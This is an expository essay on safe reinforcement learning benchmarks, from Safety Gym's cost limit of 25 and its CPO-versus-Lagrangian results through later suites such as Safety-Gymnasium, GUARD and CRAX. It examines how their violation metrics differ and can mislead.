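Safety Gym contains three robots. Point slides on a flat plane and has one control for turning and another for driving. Car has two driven wheels and must coordinate them to turn or go straight. Doggo has four legs with three controls each. Its designers intended random movements to keep it upright and carry it some distance, so that it would not have to learn to stand before learning anything else.

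Each robot can do three tasks. In Goal, it drives to a series of target areas. In Button, it presses whichever button is lit. In Push, it moves a box into a target area. When the robot succeeds, a new target appears and the episode continues.

The benchmark gives a bonus for each success and a small reward for progress. Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal*, a documentation page from a later suite that includes the same task, gives the progress reward as

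$$r_t = \beta\,(D_{t-1} - D_t)$$

where D_t is the distance to the target after step t and β is a constant. Over a whole approach, these rewards add up to β times the distance covered towards the target, whichever route the robot took. A detour around a danger zone therefore loses no progress reward on that approach. It costs time, and the robot will reach fewer targets before the episode ends. This is why safe behaviour reduces the return.

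There are five kinds of unsafe object:

| Object | What it is | What counts as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A circle on the ground with no physical barrier | Being inside it |
| Vase | A small, movable block that represents something fragile | Touching or moving it |
| Pillar | A rigid, fixed obstacle | Touching it |
| Button | A button that is not the current target | Pressing it |
| Gremlin | An object that moves around quickly | Touching it |

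Every combination of robot and task has three levels. Level 0 has no unsafe objects and lets researchers check whether an agent can do the task. Level 1 has some unsafe objects, and level 2 has many more. In Goal, for example, level 1 has eight hazards and the one vase that the agent can hit without incurring a cost, while level 2 has ten hazards and ten vases. The nine combinations therefore produce 18 constrained environments and nine unconstrained ones.

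The objects move to new random positions at the start of every episode. Ray and colleagues randomised the layout because agents in many earlier benchmarks, including the Atari games, could do well with little or no ability to generalise. An agent in Safety Gym can't memorise a safe route, because it will practically never see the same layout twice.

Perception is easy by comparison. The robots have a simulated lidar, a sensor that detects how close objects are in each direction, with a separate reading for each kind of object. In the default version, the program fills in these readings by looking up where the objects are, so the robot never has to tell a vase from a pillar in an image, as a real robot might.

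The software can report a separate cost for each kind of object, but Ray and colleagues combined them into one signal for the benchmark. The cost is 1 at any step where the robot does anything unsafe, and 0 otherwise. Touching two vases at once therefore adds the same cost as touching one, and ten steps just inside the edge of a hazard add ten times the cost of a one-step collision with a gremlin. People wouldn't rank real accidents this way, but it makes the numbers easy to interpret.

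OpenAI hoped in 2019 that developers would one day use measures of safety to assess their systems, and that these measures would perhaps become part of government standards. Safety Gym's scores can't be used this way. Achiam said in 2021 that the benchmark was useful for checking whether a learning procedure is well designed, but "not useful" for judging a system that someone wants to deploy, and that its hazards were crude representations of those in robotics.

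### A limit of 25

A policy π passes Safety Gym's test if

$$J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\right] \le d, \qquad c_t \in \{0,1\}$$

The average number of unsafe steps per episode must be at most d. The sum is undiscounted, so late unsafe steps count as much as early ones. This improves on the 2017 CPO experiments, in which an ant could spend its last 95 steps outside the strip and still meet its limit.

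The environments do not set d. Ray and colleagues wrote that choosing this threshold is up to the system's human designer. In their own experiments, they used d = 25 for all three robots, all three tasks and both constrained levels, and gave no reason for the number.

Every episode in these experiments lasted 1,000 steps, so a limit of 25 allows a robot to be unsafe for 2.5% of the time, a cost rate of 0.025. Point and Car trained for 10 million steps, or 10,000 episodes. A run whose episodes averaged a cost of exactly 25 would contain 250,000 unsafe steps and still count as satisfying the constraint throughout training. Doggo trained for 100 million steps, so the same average would allow 2.5 million unsafe steps.

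The limit was not unusually loose for its time, though these numbers sound terrible if one imagines a robot hitting people. In the 2017 experiments, the ant in Circle had a discounted limit of 10 over 500 steps. If its violations were spread evenly, it could be outside the strip for about 5% of its steps, twice the share that Safety Gym allows. But the ant's limit in Gather was only 0.2, or about 0.1% of steps.

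Because the limit applies to average cost, a single episode can far exceed it. A robot that spends one whole episode in 40 inside a danger zone, at a cost of 1,000, and avoids the zones in the other 39 has an average cost of 1,000/40 = 25, so it meets the limit.

The measured cost in the inequality is also an imprecise estimate of a policy's true average. Point and Car collected 30,000 steps between updates, which is only 30 episodes. If episode costs had a standard deviation of 30, their average would have a standard error of about 5.5, so a policy with a true average of 25 could easily have a measured cost of 20 or 30.

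Other work nevertheless adopted the limit of 25. For example, *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) used d = 25 and 10 million training steps on the easier constrained Goal task for Point and Car. Sharing a limit makes results comparable, but it can also make 25 look like a property of the environment. The experiments with an improved Lagrangian method in Achiam's 2021 thesis used limits of 25 for Point in Goal, 50 for Car in Button and 200 for Doggo in Button. With 1,000-step episodes, a limit of 200 lets the robot be unsafe for a fifth of the time. These limits seem to reflect the difficulty of the task rather than how much harm would be acceptable. A Doggo policy with an average cost of 150 is safe under the limit of 200 but very unsafe under a limit of 25 or 50.

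### Three metrics and a ranking

A limit on the cost of one policy does not describe how safely the agent learned. Earlier researchers had handled this in different ways. Some compared learning curves by eye and preferred the one with fewer or smaller spikes, while others, including Saunders and colleagues, counted every unsafe event during training. Ray and colleagues favoured counting, and they wanted the count to include everything the agent did, not only its behaviour in separate test episodes. They recorded three numbers:

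1. The average return per episode.
2. The average cost per episode, which is the quantity the limit applies to.
3. The cost rate, which is the sum of all costs since training began divided by the number of steps.

They expected the cost rate to be controversial and gave several arguments for it. A lower rate means fewer unsafe things happened. The rate also allows comparisons between runs of different lengths, which a total would not. It is easy to compare with the limit, since multiplying it by the episode length gives the average episode cost over all of training.

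They also wanted to count all costs, not just those above the limit, because equal sums of cost typically correspond to equal amounts of risk. This is hard to reconcile with their argument about saturation. There is no reason to count costs below the limit if they no longer matter. If they do matter, a policy with a cost of 5 is safer than one with a cost of 25, and this view seems more sensible for collisions and similar accidents.

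The cost rate doesn't show how much an agent's cost varies during training. Suppose one agent has a cost of 25 in every episode, while another alternates between policies with a cost of 0 and policies with a cost of 50. Both have a cost rate of 0.025. Ray and colleagues acknowledged this weakness and considered the unstable run clearly worse. Stopping that run at an arbitrary moment would give about an even chance of ending up with a policy at twice the limit.

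A long run can also average away a bad start, as they noted. Suppose an agent averages a cost of 200 per episode for its first million steps and 20 after that. After 10 million steps it has had 380,000 unsafe steps, a rate of 0.038, which is above the limit. After 100 million steps it has had 2.18 million unsafe steps, but its rate has fallen to about 0.022, so it passes.

"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" suggested two rules for comparing training runs. Any agent that exceeds the cost limit is worse than any agent that meets it. Between two agents that meet the limit after equally long training, one is better if it has a higher return or a lower cost rate and is at least as good on the other measure. The rules do not rank two such agents if one has the higher return and the other has the lower cost rate.

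These rules put surprisingly little weight on exploration for a benchmark of safe exploration. If agent A finishes training with an average cost of 24 and a cost rate of 0.1, and agent B finishes with an average cost of 26 and a cost rate of 0.026, A ranks higher because its final policy is within the limit and B's is just outside it. Yet over 10 million training steps, A has had a million unsafe steps and B has had 260,000. Ray and colleagues did say that other rules would suit other situations, and anyone training a physical robot should probably use different rules.

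### Results

The experiments compared five algorithms. TRPO and PPO ignore cost. PPO (proximal policy optimization), from 2017, is a simpler relative of TRPO that also keeps each new policy close to the previous one. TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian add a learned penalty for cost to those two algorithms, and CPO builds the cost limit into each update. The experiments trained a policy with each algorithm three times in each of the 18 constrained environments, using different random seeds.

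Returns and costs differ a lot between environments, so Ray and colleagues divided each result by that of unconstrained PPO in the same environment. They measured violation as

$$\bar{M}_C = \frac{\max(0,\ J_C - d)}{J_C^{\text{PPO}} - d}$$

where J_C is the agent's average episode cost at the end of training and J_C^PPO is that of PPO. A violation of 0 means the agent is within the limit, and a violation of 1 means it exceeds the limit by as much as PPO does. For example, if PPO finished with a cost of 125, a violation of 0.1 would mean a cost of 35. These are the averages over all 18 environments:

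| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

The two unconstrained algorithms earned the most reward and were by far the least safe. This confirmed that an agent can't do well in these environments and also be safe by accident.

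The Lagrangian methods came very close to meeting the cost limit. Their small remaining violations may be partly noise, since the formula counts a measured cost slightly above 25 as a violation but does not offset it with one slightly below. Both methods had much lower returns than PPO, by about three quarters for PPO-Lagrangian and two thirds for TRPO-Lagrangian. Neither ranks above the other, because TRPO-Lagrangian had the higher return and PPO-Lagrangian had the lower cost rate.

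Each algorithm was run with only three seeds per environment, so small differences in the table mean little. The gap between CPO's violation of 0.593 and the Lagrangian methods' violation of about 0.02 is more reliable, because it is based on an average over 54 runs of each algorithm. Ray and colleagues warned that they had tuned the algorithms by hand and that none of the results showed the best an algorithm could do.

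The averages also conceal large differences between robots. Each cell gives return and then violation:

| Algorithm | Point | Car | Doggo |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 1.005, 0.353 | 0.794, 0.361 | 0.552, 1.065 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.565, 0.014 | 0.374, 0.022 | 0.054, 0.019 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.348, 0.054 | 0.373, 0.004 | 0.0, 0.021 |

No algorithm produced agents that walked safely with Doggo, although constrained learning had worked to some extent when moving was easier. Unconstrained agents learned to walk and earned high returns. The Lagrangian agents stayed near the cost limit but earned almost nothing. CPO's agents earned about half the return of the unconstrained PPO agents and exceeded the limit by slightly more.

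One possible reason is that a robot that can barely walk can't yet steer around anything, so the penalty teaches it to move less, and it gets too little practice to learn to walk well. In 2017, a high fixed penalty had similarly stopped the ant in Circle from earning any reward. The ranking rules still place a Doggo that achieves nothing but stays within the limit above one that walks but exceeds it.

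More unsafe objects made things harder as well. TRPO-Lagrangian kept 51% of PPO's return on level 1 but only 15% on level 2.

Running all 18 environments takes a lot of computing, so Ray and colleagues recommended six of them for researchers with limited computing power. Only one of the six uses Doggo, and scores on the six are much better. TRPO-Lagrangian's return, for example, is 0.565 on the six and 0.331 on all 18. Anyone comparing scores across papers therefore has to check which environments each paper used.

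An agent that ends training close to the cost limit may also have exceeded it earlier. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that Lagrangian methods may violate constraints while the multiplier is still adapting, and that physical systems often need further safeguards. The multiplier also tends to overshoot, which makes costs swing around the limit. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) treated this as a control problem. The ordinary multiplier responds only to the excess cost accumulated over many rounds, so the paper added responses to the current excess and to how fast the cost is rising. This reduced the swings in Safety Gym.

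### The reversal of CPO's result

In 2017, Achiam and colleagues had found that CPO kept costs close to the limit in all their environments, while the Lagrangian method did not keep them there throughout training. In the 2019 Safety Gym experiments, CPO exceeded the limit in nearly every environment and the Lagrangian methods more or less met it. OpenAI described this as "overturning a previous result in the field".

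Ray and colleagues blamed the change in results on approximation errors and inferred that the new environments were harder than those on which researchers had tested CPO before. In 2021, Achiam explained more specifically that CPO constrains only an estimate of the next policy's cost. In Safety Gym, the estimate stayed within the limit as intended, but the true cost did not, so the estimate must have been wrong.

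This explanation also suggests why the Lagrangian methods coped better with similar errors. If an agent's cost is stuck at 40 when the limit is 25, a Lagrangian method measures an excess of 15 in every round and keeps raising the penalty until the cost comes down. CPO calculates a new multiplier for every update without using the earlier excesses, so it can keep repeating the same mistake if its estimates are wrong in the same direction each time.

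Another difference between the two comparisons was that the 2019 version of CPO left out cost shaping, the safety margin for approaching danger. This may have hurt it, although CPO had nearly met the limit without the margin in a 2017 test. CPO was also sensitive to how it estimated costs. According to Achiam's thesis, the 2017 experiments needed a particular setting that gives less weight to costs further in the future. Without it, CPO badly overestimated how strongly the cost would respond to a policy change, and took unsafe steps on the more complex robots.

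The Lagrangian method in the 2017 comparison may also have performed worse than it could have because it had too little tuning. Achiam and colleagues tried only two learning rates for its multiplier, 0.001 and 0.01, and reported results for the better one. The earlier experiments covered few tasks, though none of this shows that they were wrong.

*Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) later found the same weakness in CPO on tasks from Safety Gym and on Circle. CPO earned the highest return on two of the tasks, including a version of Circle, but the paper reports that CPO violated the constraint on four. Hard environments therefore probably don't fully explain CPO's failures.

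CPO has still kept its original reputation. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) credits it with showing that neural network policies can learn control tasks while "maintaining safety throughout training". This fairly describes the 2017 experiments, but not CPO's results in Safety Gym. The survey also repeats the 2019 conclusion that Safety Gym's environments call for stronger or better-tuned algorithms.

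### Learning from accidents that keep happening

Better tuning could help only so much, because none of the five algorithms uses replay, the repeated learning from stored records that DQN relied on. They collect a batch of episodes with the current policy, update the policy and throw the batch away. Ray and colleagues acknowledged that model-free methods without replay are "fundamentally limited" because they must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them.

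If an agent of this kind met a limit of zero, its next batch would contain no unsafe steps, and it could forget the danger, like the agents that Lipton and colleagues studied. A limit of 25 avoids this, uncomfortably, by allowing unsafe steps to continue. A policy right at the limit produces about 750 of them in every batch of 30 episodes, so the agent always has fresh examples.

This makes Safety Gym's first results a poor guide to how safe learning could be on a real machine. They show how well a particular family of algorithms can keep the average cost per episode near a set limit while accidents continue. Ray and colleagues thought that methods with a memory or a model were especially promising for reducing accidents. A memory lets an agent keep learning from past accidents, and a model can help it predict new ones, but neither prevents the first accidents of an agent that starts without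 prior knowledge.

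## How later benchmarks count violations, 2020 to 2026

In Safety Gym, each unsafe step had a cost of 1, an episode lasted 1,000 steps, and the published experiments allowed an average cost of 25 per episode. Later suites kept some of these choices and changed others, so the same robot behavior can count as safe in one suite and unsafe in another.

### What each suite counts

*Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, 2022) has 16 environments, in which a ball, a car, a drone and a four-legged ant each do four tasks drawn from earlier papers. The tasks include Circle and Gather from the CPO experiments and one similar to Safety Gym's Goal. Gronauer evaluates only the finished policy and ignores violations during training, which makes sense if the policy is trained in a simulator and then transferred to a real robot.

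Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021), in *safe-control-gym*, took a stricter approach from control engineering. Their suite has a cart that balances a pole and two simplified drones. A constraint is a function c of the state x and the control input u, and it has to hold at every step i:

$$c(x_i, u_i) \le 0 \quad \text{for all } i$$

The paper reports the fraction of time each controller spent in violation. It sets no budget for violations, so a good result is near zero.

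Safety Gym became hard to install because it relied on software that nobody maintained after 2021. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt it and added robots, multi-agent tasks, and tasks with camera images. It also added velocity tasks, in which a robot earns reward for moving fast but must stay below a speed limit. Researchers already used such tasks widely, but there was no official library for them, according to Safety-Gymnasium's package description.

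*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) also extended Safety Gym. Some of its danger zones are "ghosts" that move slowly towards the robot, and the limit in its experiments is zero.

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) presents the most recent suite, which runs the simulation on a graphics processor to make much larger experiments practical. The tasks include driving to goals, walking under a low ceiling and walking with some feet off the ground. Tomilin and colleagues also mention two suites from 2025 that don't use robots. HASARD takes place in a first-person shooter game, and SafeOR-Gym uses problems from operations research, the field where constrained Markov decision processes originated.

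| Suite | What triggers a cost | Cost of an unsafe step | Episode | Limit | Number reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | Leaving a safe zone, touching a bomb or obstacle, speeding | Not specified | Up to 250, 500 or 1,000 steps | 25, 10 or 0.2 | Average cost of the finished policy, divided by the limit |
| safe-control-gym | Breaking a bound on the state or the control input | Violated or not | Fixed number of steps; one cart-pole version ends if the pole tilts too far | No violation at any step | Fraction of time in violation |
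| Safety-Gymnasium | Touching or entering an unsafe object, crossing a wall, speeding | 1 for speeding | 1,000 steps in the ant velocity task | 25 | Average cost divided by the limit |
| GUARD | Entering or touching a still or moving danger zone | Same rule for still and moving zones | Length makes no difference to a limit of zero | 0 | Cost and cost rate, divided by those of TRPO |
| CRAX | Hazards, speed, height, forbidden foot contact, leaving an area | 0 or a fixed amount in some tasks, graded in others | Up to 200, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 steps; a fall ends it for most walking robots | 25 | Average cost, and the share of tasks with a cost below 25 |

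### The spread of 25

Ray and colleagues' unexplained limit of 25 stayed in use longer than their software. Gronauer used it in nine of the 16 environments, but set a limit of 10 for most robots in the goal task and 0.2 in Gather. Ji and colleagues compared algorithms at 25, and Tomilin and colleagues made it the default for all eight CRAX tasks. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) cited Safety-Gymnasium's 25 as their example of a positive limit, and objected to any positive limit where one violation would be catastrophic.

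Neither Gronauer nor Tomilin and colleagues relate the limit of 25 to an acceptable amount of harm. It seems to have spread because researchers want comparable results. That is a decent reason to share a limit, but sharing this one doesn't make results comparable, because 25 means different things in different benchmarks.

One difference is the length of the episode. If an unsafe step costs 1, a limit of 25 allows the following:

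| Longest episode | Where | Share of steps that may be unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 200 steps | CRAX, robot arm | 12.5% |
| 250 steps | Bullet-Safety-Gym, ball | 10% |
| 500 steps | Bullet-Safety-Gym, car and drone | 5% |
| 1,000 steps | CRAX, driving to goals | 2.5% |
| 2,000 steps | CRAX, pushing a block | 1.25% |

The same limit is thus ten times as permissive for the robot arm as for the robot that pushes a block.

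An episode that ends early also has less time to accumulate cost. In CRAX, a humanoid that broke the speed limit at every step but fell over after 20 steps would have an episode cost of 20 and count as safe. In Geibel and Wysotzki's work, the accident ended the episode, but in CRAX the fall is a separate failure that can end the episode before further violations are counted. CRAX adds a cost for falling in only one of its tasks, a walk along a path with danger zones.

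### Graded costs

Some CRAX tasks take severity into account by making the cost grow with the size of the violation. For a round danger zone that the robot can drive through, the cost is

$$c_t = w \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\text{distance to the centre}}{\text{radius}}\right)$$

where w is a weight that the designer chooses. With w = 1, the cost is close to 1 at the centre and falls to 0 at the edge.

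Suppose a robot spends 200 steps of an episode nine tenths of the way from the center of a zone to its edge. Each step adds 0.1 to the episode's cost, for a total of 20, which is within the limit. Under Safety Gym's rule, each of those steps adds 1, so the same episode has a cost of 200, eight times the limit.

Grading the cost is sensible when grazing a zone is less harmful than driving through its middle. However, a total of 25 then no longer corresponds to a particular number of unsafe steps. The total also depends on w, so the designer again has to choose a weight, which was one of the objections to penalties. CRAX also adds up the costs of all the zones a robot is in, whereas Safety Gym capped the cost at 1 per step.

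### Speed limits

In Safety-Gymnasium's velocity tasks, the cost is 1 at every step where the robot exceeds a speed threshold and 0 otherwise, according to the *Safe Velocity* documentation page. The threshold is half the top speed that PPO, which ignores cost, reached after a million training steps.

This is a limit on performance more than a hazard. Nothing in the simulation goes wrong at the threshold, and a better-trained PPO agent would have produced a different one. In fact, the thresholds changed between versions:

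| Robot | Threshold in version 0 | Threshold in version 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.373 | 0.740 |
| Swimmer | 0.048 | 0.228 |
| Humanoid | 2.348 | 1.415 |
| Ant | 2.575 | 2.622 |

A humanoid that walks at a steady speed of 2 never breaks the limit in version 0 but breaks it at every step in version 1. A hopper moving at a steady speed of 0.6 breaks the limit at every step in version 0 but never in version 1.

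In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues describe the speed limit at the easiest level as 1.0 times the speed of an unconstrained robot, but their figures match the version 1 thresholds, which are half of PPO's top speed. Their results suggest that half is right. PPO's average cost on the humanoid task at this level was 1,153, and PPO could hardly have broken the limit so often if the limit were its usual speed.

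Speed limits are much easier to obey than danger zones are to avoid. Ji and colleagues found that CPO stayed within the limit of 25 on all six velocity tasks but on only eight of the 20 navigation tasks, while PPO-Lagrangian did so on five and 14. They link the difference to randomness, since the navigation tasks vary much more from one episode to the next. A robot can also slow down at any time, whereas avoiding a zone takes some skill at steering. Testing a method only on velocity tasks therefore shows little about how well it avoids obstacles.

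Ji and colleagues write that every safe algorithm met the limit on the velocity tasks, but their table has four exceptions among 48 results. Two exceed the limit only slightly, while TRPO-Lagrangian's humanoid had 2.38 times the permitted cost. In a separate comparison, they ran the same algorithm on the same task using other people's code. OpenAI's version had a cost of 0.01 times the limit, but it earned only 5% of PPO's reward, so that humanoid barely did the task. Gronauer's version had a cost of 0.79 times the limit and earned about as much reward as Ji and colleagues' own version. Whether an algorithm meets the limit evidently depends partly on its implementation.

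### Testing the finished policy

CPO exceeded the limit in nearly every Safety Gym environment in 2019, but in Gronauer's results it met the limit in 13 of 16 environments. Gronauer attributes the difference to steadily reducing the random noise in the agents' actions to zero during training, whereas Ray and colleagues had kept it constant. The final test also had no noise. With this change in training, CPO usually met the limit even without cost shaping, the safety margin from 2017.

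This is plausible, because a robot that drives close to a danger zone will sometimes enter it if its steering is slightly random. But the tasks and the method of choosing results also differed. Gronauer tried nine combinations of settings for each constrained algorithm in each environment, averaged each over four training runs, and kept the one with the highest return among those that met the limit. An algorithm therefore passed if at least one of its nine combinations met the limit. That is useful to someone who can search for settings in a simulator, but it shows less about how CPO would do on a new robot at the first attempt.

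Even with this generous rule, every algorithm violated constraints during training. Gronauer concluded that this family of methods may be unsuitable for learning on real robots where constraints must always hold.

The comparison by Yuan and colleagues suggests that prior knowledge can help. They gave one controller a physical model of the cart and pole with deliberately wrong parameters. The controller corrected the model from data and used it to plan ahead. It needed far fewer examples to reduce its violations than PPO with a safety layer like that of Dalal and colleagues, although the two ended up about equally good. The controller also learned the task itself from far fewer examples, which Yuan and colleagues attribute largely to its having a reasonable model from the start. Abbeel and Ng took this kind of prior knowledge from a human pilot.

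### Costs relative to an unsafe agent

Zhao and colleagues set the cost limit at zero, the clearest target of any suite here, but CPO and the Lagrangian methods rarely reached it. Their paper summarises safety by dividing each algorithm's cost by that of TRPO, which ignores cost. This ratio works well for ranking algorithms on a single task, but it doesn't show whether an algorithm is safe, because a tenth of a very large cost may still be large.

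Relative cost can also mislead when the task changes. Zhao and colleagues replaced eight still danger zones with eight ghosts and found that most algorithms' relative costs fell. They took this as a sign that the algorithms learned safer behaviour and coped well with the harder constraint. But TRPO's cost, the denominator in relative cost, went up. Suppose TRPO's cost rises from 20 to 80 and a constrained algorithm's cost rises from 10 to 20. The algorithm's relative cost falls from 0.5 to 0.25, although the robot commits twice as many violations. The finding may be correct for some of the algorithms, but relative costs alone can't establish it.

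### Discounted in theory, undiscounted in reports

Gronauer and Ray and colleagues define the cost of an episode as a plain sum and report the same sum. The papers on Safety-Gymnasium, GUARD and CRAX define it with a discount factor γ, as most of the theory does:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c_t\right] \le d$$

Tomilin and colleagues nevertheless report undiscounted total costs and compare them with the same d. Limiting the total cost to d is very different from limiting the discounted cost to d. With γ = 0.99, a robot with a steady cost of 0.25 per step has a discounted cost of 0.25/(1 − 0.99) = 25, exactly at the limit. Over 1,000 steps, its total cost is 250, ten times the limit.

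Timing matters even more. A robot that had no violations for 500 steps and then spent the remaining 500 in a danger zone would have a total cost of 500 but a discounted cost of only about 0.65. The theory section of such a paper defines safety by discounted cost, so this robot would count as extremely safe.

Training code often constrains something closer to the total cost of an episode than to the discounted sum. CRAX's version of PPO-Lagrangian adjusts its multiplier by comparing the average cost per step with 25 divided by the episode length. The mismatch then mostly affects the theory, because a guarantee about the discounted sum doesn't apply to the number in the results table.

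PPOSauté applies a discount to the agent's cost budget and gives the agent the remaining budget as an extra input. In the CRAX experiments on driving to goals, a budget discount of 0.95 led to an average cost of about 100. At 0.999 the cost was 0.2, but the robot earned no reward. The high cost at 0.95 may have occurred because the robot could never use up its budget. With that discount, a cost of 1 at every step adds up to only 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, which is below the budget of 25 if the budget applies to the discounted sum.

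CRAX's formal definition is also stricter than its test about starting states. The definition requires the expected cost to stay below the limit from every starting state, while the test averages the cost over 128 episodes with different starts. A policy that exceeds the limit on hard layouts could therefore pass the test if its cost on easy ones is low enough.

Researchers are not always careful about which definition a suite uses. Tomilin and colleagues cite safe-control-gym as an example of a limit on expected discounted cost, although the suite's own paper requires constraints to hold at every step.

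### The CRAX comparison

CRAX contains the broadest recent comparison of these algorithms. Tomilin and colleagues trained seven constrained methods and plain PPO on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with 500 million steps per run and ten random seeds. Safety Gym's experiments used three seeds and, for the simpler robots, 10 million steps. The CRAX evaluation takes two weeks on one graphics processor, and Tomilin and colleagues estimate that it would take close to a year with Safety-Gymnasium.

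A method is safe on a task if its average episode cost is below 25, and it wins if it has the highest reward among the safe methods. There are 24 combinations of task and level. The last column is a recount of the same results with a pass mark of 27 instead of 25:

| Method | How it treats cost | Wins | Safe (cost below 25) | Cost of 27 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 2 | 12% | 12% |
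| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| PPOSauté | Shows the agent its remaining budget | 1 | 25% | 25% |
| CRPO | Switches between raising reward and lowering cost | 3 | 58% | 88% |
| P3O | Raises a penalty while the cost is too high | 8 | 71% | 88% |
| PPOPID | Learns a penalty and damps its swings | 1 | 79% | 100% |
| FOCOPS | Restricts each update, as CPO does | 6 | 83% | 96% |
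| PPO-Lagrangian | Learns a penalty | 2 | 96% | 100% |

No method dominated. PPO-Lagrangian was the most reliably safe but seldom earned the highest reward. P3O won most often but exceeded the limit in seven of 24 cases. PPO was safe in three cases, where the limit was too loose to matter.

The recount shows that these percentages depend heavily on very small differences in cost. PPOPID failed half of the tasks at the middle level, with costs of 25.2, 25.3, 26.1 and 26.5. Raising the pass mark to 27 gives five of the methods similar results and does not change the results of the other three. The large gap in the table therefore separates methods that steer towards the limit from those that ignore it, penalise cost at a fixed rate or fail to track the budget. The order within the better group is much less certain, because a method that aims for exactly 25 will land slightly above it about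 as often as slightly below.

Wins are just as sensitive to small differences in cost. On the easiest level of driving to goals, FOCOPS had a higher reward than PPO-Lagrangian, 37.2 to 34.3, but PPO-Lagrangian won because its cost of 24.9 was within the limit and FOCOPS's cost of 25.1 was over it.

A method may also be safe but earn almost no reward. At the hardest level of the task where a six-legged robot must keep four of its feet off the ground, all five of the better methods were safe, with costs below 2. None of them earned a reward above 0.1, compared with 15.6 for PPO, yet P3O's 0.1 counts as one of its eight wins.

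Constrained methods did not always give up reward. On the middle level of driving to goals, FOCOPS earned 73.3 and stayed within the limit, while PPO earned 30.0. Tomilin and colleagues use PPO as a rough guide to what an agent can earn when it ignores safety. PPO's lower score may be because this level adds solid obstacles, which also get in the way of a robot that ignores them. Dividing every reward by PPO's, as several suites do, therefore doesn't always measure how much reward an agent gives up for safety.

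### Violations during training

Tomilin and colleagues also measured how far each method exceeded the limit while it learned:

$$\text{cumulative violation} = \frac{1}{d\,(T_1 - T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1} \max\big(\hat{C}(t) - d,\ 0\big)\,dt$$

Here Ĉ(t) is the average episode cost after t steps of training, and training runs from T₀ to T₁. A value of 0.5 means that the cost exceeded the limit by an average of 50% over training.

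Unlike Safety Gym's cost rate, this measure distinguishes steady agents from unstable ones. With a limit of 25, an agent whose cost is always 25 has a cumulative violation of 0, while one whose cost alternates between 0 and 50 has 0.5. But the measure ignores all harm below the limit, which the cost rate counts.

On the easiest level, P3O learned fastest on average but also had the largest violations on seven of the eight tasks. On the humanoid velocity task, its average excess over the limit during training was larger than the limit itself, although its final policy was safe. PPOPID violated the limit less than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either did, as its designers had intended. The table of final results doesn't show either finding, but both would probably matter more than the number of wins for a robot that learns in the real world.

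Ray and colleagues had hoped that algorithms with a memory of past experience would need fewer accidents. CRAX includes a small test of one, SACLag, which stores the latest million steps and learns a penalty for cost. Its final policies met the limit on all four tasks that Tomilin and colleagues tried. On two of them, its costs were only 5.4 and 0.4, while PPO-Lagrangian used most of the allowed cost but earned more reward. These results are encouraging, but they cover only the finished policies, so they don't show whether SACLag had fewer accidents during training.

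### Learning from images

Most of these robots, like those in Safety Gym, receive ready-made measurements of their surroundings. Tomilin and colleagues repeated part of the comparison using 64-by-64-pixel colour images from either a camera on the robot or an external one.

On five of the eight tasks, no method learned anything useful from images, not even PPO, which had no cost limit. On the other three, every method earned less reward with the robot's own camera than with measurements, and even less with the outside view. The cost limit was also harder to meet with images, particularly with the outside view. Safe learning from images therefore remains an open problem in CRAX, although PPO's failure suggests that on most tasks the difficulty is learning from images at all.

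### Seeds and settings

Two training runs of the same algorithm can end very differently, so a fair comparison needs several. To find out how many, Tomilin and colleagues trained every method 20 times on each of the easiest tasks. With two runs, the 95% confidence interval, the range within which the true average probably lies, extended about 90% either side of the measured average. With three runs this fell to 40%, and with five to 22%. Further runs narrowed it less.

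They settled on ten, which left an uncertainty of about 5% on the easiest tasks and 30% on the hardest. Even 5% of a cost of 25 is more than 1, which means many of the narrow passes and failures in the main comparison could easily have been reversed.

Using only three seeds can also make results look more certain than they are. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results. This casts some doubt on small differences in the Safety Gym experiments and in Gronauer's, which used four seeds.

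Settings mattered at least as much as the choice of method. PPO's clip parameter limits how far one update can change the policy. The main comparison set it to 0.3, a value from software tuned for robots without safety limits. In a separate test on the block-pushing task, lowering it to 0.1 raised the rewards of PPO-Lagrangian, PPOPID and P3O from between 25 and 34 to more than 80, while their costs stayed close to 25. FOCOPS, which doesn't use this parameter, had led all three on that task with a reward of about 50, but it then fell behind them.

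## Stricter definitions of a safe episode, and how standard algorithms fare under them

Suppose two policies each drive the robot for 100 episodes, with a cost of 1 for every unsafe step and a limit of 25. Policy A has a cost of 0 in 90 episodes and 100 in the other ten. Policy B has a cost of 20 in every episode. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) uses policy A as an example of what a limit on average cost can hide.

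| Measure | Policy A | Policy B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 10 | 20 | A |
| Episodes over the limit of 25 | 10% | 0% | B |
| Episodes with any violation | 10% | 100% | A |
| Tail cost (mean of the worst 10%) | 100 | 20 | B |

Both policies meet the limit on average cost, but which one is safer depends on the harm. If each unsafe step is a collision with a person, A is safer, because it causes 1,000 collisions in 100 episodes and B causes 2,000. If each unsafe step is a moment when a motor overheats, and the motor can withstand 25 such moments per episode but not 100, B is safer, because only A will burn out the motor.

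### Limits on bad episodes

A *chance constraint* limits how often an episode may go over the limit:

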